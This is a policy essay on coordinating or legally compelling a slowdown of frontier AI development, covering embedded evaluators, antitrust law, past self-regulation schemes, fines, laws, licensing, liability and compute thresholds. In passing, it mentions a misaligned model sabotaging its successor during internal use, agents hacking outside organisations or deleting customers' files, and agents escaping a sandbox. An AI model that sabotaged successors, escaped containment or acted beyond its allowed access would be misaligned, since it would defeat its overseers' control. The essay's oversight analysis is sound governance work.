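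### Agreeing on when to stop

The accord does not include the shared industry standards for "when development should slow or stop" that OpenAI called for in a policy post. OpenAI argued that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough. It cited a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

A shared threshold would fix a weakness of the existing safety frameworks, where each company chooses its own danger level and the strictest company stops first. It would also create a dispute about who bears the burden of stopping. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both have promised to stop at the same threshold until they have adequate safeguards. A reaches the threshold in January and stops. B reaches it in April and stops too. If A still doesn't have adequate safeguards by then,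 it will have lost its lead.

Under *Coordinated Pausing*, B would also have to pause related work in January, so A would keep its lead. A would prefer this, but B might well refuse, because it would be holding back a model that is not yet dangerous, largely to protect a competitor's position. A company that expects to lead will therefore want a different agreement from one that expects to follow. A deal may be easiest to reach when nobody is sure who will be ahead.

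A company that does not want to stop can also avoid it by testing its own model badly. Companies that share a threshold therefore also need shared tests or a common auditor. *Coordinated Pausing* includes a common auditor in another of its four versions.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Ordinary outside testers usually get a nearly finished model, limited time and whatever documents the company chooses to provide. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. They can then judge whether the company is keeping its commitments, find its blind spots and report incidents.

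The case for embedded evaluators is strongest when the danger arises before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a misaligned model might sabotage its successor while the company is still using it internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. If a company's monitoring system covers only 80% of the places where a model runs, testing the model will not reveal the gap. Apollo's argument is a good one, although Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

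Under a pacing agreement, embedded evaluators could check when a training run started, how many chips it used, and whether researchers were using a model they had promised not to use. Most of these factual questions are much easier to answer than whether a model is safe.

Anthropic has moved fairly quickly since September. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, was working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

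Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The difference between a veto and a redaction can be small. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, which left the public able to read the verdict but not check it. Anthropic's rivals, whom a pacing agreement has to reassure, could not check it either.

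OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but found that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge, though he hoped he was wrong. If he is right, signing a vague joint commitment gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one it had set for itself 17 days earlier.

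### How far they resemble bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. They review each bank's risk management as well as its accounts, and they can spot a bad practice before it causes a loss. The comparison holds for this monitoring work.

The comparison between METR and bank examiners fails because METR lacks their authority. A bank cannot keep its examiners out or refuse to show them its records. The agencies that employ them can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can ask for records, criticise and publish, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. He also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,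 and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

Funding is another difficulty. Banks pay for much of their own supervision, and American banks have some choice of supervisor because they can switch charter types. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. But a bank must always have a government supervisor, whereas Anthropic could decide to have no embedded evaluators. Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. METR seems to meet that test better than Accenture, which makes money by helping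 businesses deploy AI.

METR publishes findings, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, who keep most of theirs confidential. Legal authority also achieves little if nobody uses it. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the power to act, but moved too slowly. Embedded evaluators with legal backing might therefore still fail, and those without it have to rely on the company caring about what they publish.

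### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American competition law makes even a sincere pacing agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and courts normally condemn the deal without asking whether the bakers had a good reason. An agreement to delay the release of better AI models looks similar, because customers are left with worse models for longer.

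A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that only Congress could make an exception to antitrust law on that ground. AI companies that said competition made their products dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

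Regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pacing agreement among AI companies would differ because it would slow a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it. Courts might treat it differently for that reason, but no AI company can be sure that they would.

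Companies can usually share information about security flaws, agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, or each hire an auditor without running this risk, as long as they don't use the meetings to fix prices or output. The four layers of the accord are therefore fairly safe. Amodei's limit on the rate of progress is the risky part, and he acknowledged in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination are legally challenging. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent even a verified, coordinated pause.

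The first lawsuit came on 18 September, within a week of Altman's pledge. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to something, because similar opinions or behaviour are not enough. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition. The suit therefore looks weak if the executives only wrote essays and praised each other's. It would look much stronger if the companies slowed down together. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times the damage they suffered.

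Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. He is right about most safety work, since OpenAI can fix its sandboxes and bring in evaluators without anybody's permission. But without a waiver, the two companies would risk violating antitrust law if they agreed on a date for their next training runs.

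*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for a few dominant companies could easily cover deals that have nothing to do with safety. Guidance is easier to withdraw, and Anthropic had asked for it in *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* (2023). But guidance only describes what regulators intend to do, so it would not stop subscribers from suing, as they did in the September lawsuit.

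The White House's involvement in the accord does not settle the matter either, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that informal approval by government officials does not protect companies that fix prices. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might work better. It gives companies a defence in antitrust cases if they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government. The government would have to find that the agreement was necessary for national defence, and officials would supervise the meetings. A pacing agreement made this way would still be voluntary, but the companies could not make it without the government.

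### Whether the industry should choose its own pace

The political objection to a pacing agreement is related to the legal one. Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely. But he doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and thinks Amodei's essay is a reason to stop giving him so much power. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race. By September it was ahead of OpenAI and had made a profit two quarters in a row.

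The leading company has a lot to gain from a slowdown, even if it sincerely fears a disaster. If every company improves at half speed, the leader stays ahead for twice as long and has more time to sign up customers. Companies would also be tempted to choose a pace that suits them, which could be too fast for the public and still slow enough to keep out newcomers.

Amodei can answer that he wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and that his November essay goes further and outlines legislation. That is a reasonable answer about his long-term aim. In the meantime, the companies decide whether and how much to slow down, and the people who would be harmed by a mistake have no part in the decision.

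### Three older industry schemes

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster or under the threat of legislation, and their records are long enough to measure.

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. American chemical companies responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member of their trade association had to adopt. For many years no outsider checked whether members followed the codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using pollution data for about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members had tended to pollute more than comparable companies, and after joining they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because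 companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

Later work supports this but complicates it. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. In a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, the accord could do quite a lot to stop agents from deleting customers' files but much less to slow the race.

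European carmakers made a more precise promise in 1998, when their association, ACEA, pledged to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 in 2008. Official tests measured every model, so carmakers could not hide the result. By 2008 new cars in the European Union averaged about 154 grams, which meant the industry had achieved around 70% of the promised cut.

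The target applied to the association's average, so no individual company could break it. A company that sold heavy, profitable cars could leave the others to meet the target. European competition officials had approved the agreement partly because it left each carmaker free to choose its own level. A pacing agreement might face the same difficulty, since the individual limits that would make it effective would also make it look like a cartel.

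In 2009 the European Union replaced the voluntary agreement with a law that set an emissions target for each manufacturer and fined it for every gram above the target. Average emissions had fallen by about 1.5% a year under the agreement, and they fell by about 3.5% a year from 2008 to 2015. But part of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. Carmakers had improved their test results more than their real-world emissions, and any AI law that relies on a fixed benchmark carries a similar risk.

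The third scheme worked best. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, every American company that operated a nuclear power plant joined the new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years, usually for two weeks, and grade it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but INPO shows them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant faces peers who know its grade. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Plants also ran at 88% of full capacity in 2000, up from 56% in 1980. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because regulation became stricter and electricity markets changed over the same period.

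| Scheme | Who checked | Cost of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Members themselves, for many years | Almost none | Pollution fell more slowly than at other companies; fewer accidents |
| Carmakers' agreement | Official tests of every model | Threat of a law for everyone | About 70% of the promised cut |
| INPO | Expert inspectors | Shame among peers, dearer insurance, a regulator that could close the plant | Unplanned shutdowns fell by more than 85% |
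| White House accord | An auditor each company chooses | None stated | Too early to tell |

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) attributes INPO's success partly to the fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every nuclear plant. The operators also had little reason to keep safety knowledge secret from each other, because most sold electricity to their own local customers and did not compete.

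INPO also had strong outside support. The operators' insurer took INPO's grades into account when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down. The commission's power mattered most when a company ignored its peers. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed it after learning operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

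AI companies have some of this shared fear. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and more than a thousand of their employees signed a statement the month OpenAI disclosed the incident. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and each could gain business if the other had an embarrassing but not catastrophic accident. They also have secrets to protect, as Anthropic's redactions show. The signatories do not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer, whereas INPO included every US nuclear operator.

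The companies could copy INPO's private grading without waiting for a new law. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly. An evaluator could grade each company's controls on the same scale and show the grades to all six chief executives. Each company would learn whether its rivals were being careful, and the grades would reveal little about how anyone trains a model. A company with a bad grade could still ignore it, as Peach Bottom's owners did until the regulator closed their plant.

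## What a binding constraint on development would need

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom because it had powers that no AI evaluator has. Its rules required licensed operators to stay alert in the control room, so sleeping on duty was plainly a breach. The commission could inspect the plant or shut it without the owner's permission. The shutdown lasted about two years and cost the owner far more than the $1.25 million fine the commission later imposed. Every other American reactor needed the same kind of licence, so obeying the rules did not put the owner at a disadvantage.

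A binding constraint on AI development would need roughly the same things. Any limit consists of a condition and a duty that follows from it. If the developer decides whether its model meets the condition, it can drop the limit whenever it likes, so somebody else has to decide, and has to be able to detect a breach and punish it. In a race, the limit also has to apply to rivals. That gives six elements:

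1. a measurable trigger, such as an amount of computing or a test score;
2. a duty that follows, such as stopping a training run;
3. an authority that is independent of the developer;
4. a means of detecting breaches;
5. a penalty larger than the gain from a breach;
6. coverage of every serious competitor.

Coverage matters because a safety floor in Armstrong and colleagues' race model does little good if it binds only the leader.

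Voluntary schemes already have some of these elements, such as the trigger and the duty in OpenAI's framework, but they lack the independent authority and the penalty.

### Why a fixed fine can fail

A developer that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain *G* is larger than *pF*, where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and fine it and *F* is the fine. The smallest fine that deters it is therefore *G*/*p*.

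A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could gain $500 million by skipping a compulsory six-week wait. The table shows what it could expect to pay under the maximum fines in three existing laws.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Expected cost if caught half the time | Expected cost if caught one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
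| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
| European Union, 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $300 million |

The state fines are far too small to deter breaches, even if the authorities catch every one. The European fine is large enough if regulators catch half of all breaches but not if they catch a fifth, so hiring more inspectors can matter as much as raising the fine.

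Even the European fine may be too small if the lead is worth more. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion total addressable market. Such estimates are usually generous, and they measure revenue, not profit. But if breaking a rule won the imaginary developer even a thousandth of that market, or $30 billion, and it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $60 billion to deter it, which is more than it earns in a year.

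A fine that grows with the length of the breach works better than a fixed one. The imaginary developer gains about $12 million for each day of the wait it skips. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of $24 million a day would roughly cancel that gain, however long the breach lasted.

The authorities could also take the gain away, for example by making the developer withdraw the model. Breaking the rule is then profitable only if (1 − *p*)*G* is larger than *pF*. At a 50% chance of detection, the necessary fine falls from $1 billion to $500 million, and at 80% it falls from $625 million to $125 million. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. The developer of a frontier model, though, may already have used it to train a successor, and its researchers will remember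 what they learned.

This calculation treats a fine as a price, but companies often obey laws even when the fines are small. Delaware courts, for instance, do not allow directors to knowingly break the law for profit. So California's law probably has more effect than you would expect from a $1 million fine. But that helps only if the law forbids what people are worried about.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

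The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and has extra rules for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). A provider can contest this by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Otherwise, it must address risks that include hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

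These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, and fine a company solely for refusing an information request.

The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk instead, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, which directly turns a voluntary promise into a constraint. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That article also mentions "periodic penalty payments" but sets no daily rate.

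California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This last requirement comes closest to regulating development, but the state has no power to stop development in response to a summary.

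In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban.

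| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable from** | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Trigger** | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| **Duty** | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
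| **Independent authority** | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general, enforcing rules that the developer largely writes | Attorney general and a new state office, with frameworks that developers write |
| **Detection** | Documents, model tests, complaints, whistleblowers | Company reports, whistleblowers | Mostly company reports |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
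| **Coverage** | Anyone who places a model on the EU market | Large developers within the state's reach | Large developers whose models are built or used in the state |
| **Power to stop a release** | Yes, through a request backed by fines | None | None |
| **Power to stop training** | None stated | None | None |

The two state laws mainly require disclosure. (Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.) Only the EU's law can halt anything, and it can halt only sales in Europe. A company would lose many customers, which might well be a larger penalty than the fine.

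The AI Act is much weaker for models that a company uses only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps its best model in-house can therefore argue that the Act does not apply to it, at least until the developer plans a European release. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

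### Licences and powers to block a release

Licensing would make a developer wait for an agency's approval before releasing a model, whereas an agency that only has the power to block releases must act in time to stop one. An understaffed agency will therefore hold up harmless models under licensing, and let dangerous ones through if it can only block releases.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. By contrast, the Trump administration stated in Executive Order 14409 that its voluntary scheme does not authorise licensing.

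A government could require a licence before training, before release, or both. American nuclear operators, for example, traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. A training licence would constrain development directly, but officials would have to decide before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. They could base a release licence on tests of the finished model, but the developer would still be free to use that model internally.

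In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a blocking power instead of a general licence. Models above a computing threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency, or private organisations it authorised, would do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposal supplies most of the six elements for release, but it does not cover training.

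Amodei's model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Its recent record is mixed. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months, which shows the value of being able to reverse a decision. The release of an AI model is harder to reverse, and impossible to reverse if the developer has published the parameters.

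### Amodei's rules for work inside companies

Amodei's November 2026 essay extends his proposal to work inside companies. Amodei bases his outline for legislation on five principles:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit frontier models.
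3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed.
5. Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block internal training and use, as well as releases, through a defined administrative process. This is a large change from June. It would let an agency act before a dangerous model exists, and it would cover models that developers never release.

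The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. If a developer finished training a model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to build better models until somewhere between 30 April and 30 May. They could use it for safety work in the meantime, and the company could sell it. (Anthropic's own wait is 14 days.)

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model of AI progress to estimate that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer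 might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

Lifland supports the two-month delay but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, while Amodei believes companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough. The delay is therefore useful on either view, but it comes much closer to satisfying Amodei.

The authorities would also have to find out whether researchers were using a new model before its waiting period ended. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the computing time, the type of work and often the user and the model. Auditors could then check how much computing went into capabilities research, and whether any of it used a model still in its waiting period.

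Dean and Larsen use the same records for a different rule, which limits the share of its computing that a company can spend on making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They do not think the basic version of their method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 20% might be spending 26%, nearly a third more than it reported but still far less than 66%.

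| Proposal | Acts on release | Acts on development |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to release | Yes | No |
| Licence to train | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Blocking or reversing releases (June) | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments (November) | Yes | Yes, but mainly by requiring information |
| Tests and audits with a blocking power (November) | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators (November) | Yes, by detecting breaches | Yes, by detecting breaches |
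| Wait of 60 to 90 days (November) | No | Yes |
| Capability thresholds (November) | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability | Yes, after harm | Yes, after harm |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes, if it succeeds |

### Liability and court orders

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence rules, an injured person has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what careful AI development looks like. Strict liability removes that requirement and gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, including slower development.

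The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

Compulsory insurance, the usual proposal, would make reckless development more expensive, but it may not be available on this scale. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that when a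 smaller accident shows that a developer ran an uninsurable risk, a court could make it pay extra damages for that risk. The developer would then pay while it still existed, but only if a smaller accident came before a catastrophe.

Amodei wants to add regulation while keeping the existing law, under which companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that followed the regulations could still be sued. Mowshowitz agrees, and considers liability vital but insufficient on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

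Courts can also order a company to stop before it has hurt anyone. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law over practices that include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

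If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the order would be more restrictive than any law discussed so far. A company that defied it would be in contempt of court, and a judge could keep raising the penalty until the company obeyed. But the nonprofits will probably find it hard to win. No statute forbids training a powerful model. The California law also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, and judges are often reluctant to use it to settle complex policy questions. An order would also need to define a new model, provide a way to check what the companies were doing, and address the developers that nobody had sued.

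The complaint draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Altman on the end of the world and Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These admissions are embarrassing for a company that wants to keep building, but if they helped to win the case, executives would have good reason to say less about the dangers in future.

A narrower case may have better prospects. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a sandbox that month, so it's unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the pause.

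### Choosing the trigger

All of these rules need a way to decide which models they cover, and computation is the easiest thing to measure. The number of operations in the first stage of training is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below those of California and New York.

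A developer also knows in advance how much computing power it will use to train a model. Under the AI Act, it must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. According to the recital that explains this rule, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, companies plan and allocate computing power before training. A computing threshold can therefore apply before anyone has built a dangerous model.

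But computing power is becoming a worse guide to danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter replying to that post pointed out that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, could still have used more, because Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

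The disclosure matters for the American laws because both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore seem to fall outside the definition. Anthropic still has duties under California's law if it has trained at least one larger model, but its duty to report on each new frontier model would not cover the smaller ones. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods would not have to publish them.

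A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with only 10²⁵ about 15 months later. Legislators can lower the threshold to keep up, but a lower threshold also covers more companies that are far from the frontier. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with measures of capability.

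A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about than a compute threshold. A model that can take over a well-defended network is dangerous no matter how little computing it took to train. But a capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it, so an independent authority would have to run those tests or at least supervise them.

Automated research may be the hardest capability to use as a trigger. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A company that had to stop at a certain level of automation could probably argue reasonably that it had not reached that level.

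Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested a limit on pretraining loss, a measure between computing power and capability. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a computing threshold, a limit on loss would account for better algorithms.

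Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to make its model much more dangerous without exceeding the limit.

Anthropic's figures also show how much a rule about releases can miss. They include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. The November model was clearly better than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

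Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for research than judge individual models. Such a cap works even if every safety test is poor, but it slows harmless research as much as dangerous research. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies according to features such as their spending on AI research, instead of regulating individual models. A company could not escape such regulation by training its models more efficiently.

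The best arrangement probably uses different triggers for different purposes. An authority can use spending or total computing to identify which companies to inspect, with little room for argument. It can then use capability tests to decide which models those companies may release. A waiting period or a cap on research computing can limit development even if people disagree about exactly how dangerous the next model will be.

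### Objections to binding rules

Strict rules may help the companies already ahead. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a newcomer, and it has more influence over how officials write the rules. Karpf's doubts about letting Amodei decide the pace also apply to legislation, since Anthropic has published its own bill and promised substantial money to support it.

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so they would not burden a small start-up. But they would burden companies trying to catch up with Anthropic, which are the competitors it has most reason to fear. A speed limit on the leader would give those companies time to catch up, while a costly approval process would make catching up harder.

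Who pays the testers also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. The centrally paid auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less. If legislators adopt Amodei's option of licensed private testers, these results are a strong reason not to let developers choose them.

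Slower development also delays whatever good the next models would do. Amodei expects AI to bring large advances in medicine, and a patient who dies during a delay does not benefit from the extra safety. A rule can reduce this harm by restricting research but not customers' use of the model. Under the proposed wait, for example, a hospital could use a new model before the developer's own capabilities researchers could. Amodei also argues for faster approval of new medicines, which typically takes seven to eight years. Saving one of those years would more than make up for a delay of a few months in AI, at least for patients waiting for a drug.

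Legislators might also act before they understand the problem. Amodei made this argument about 2023 and 2024, when he thought detailed rules would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks. He now believes the dangers are clear enough, and cites Claude Mythos's hacking ability as his main evidence. This evidence supports rules on hacking better than rules on loss of control, where the tests are much less settled.

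Waiting for certainty is also risky, because Congress can take years to pass a law and models change within months. Legislators can partly address this by setting the duties in law and letting an agency adjust the numbers, as Amodei proposes for the waiting period. But the agency could abuse that discretion. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests they would be necessary.

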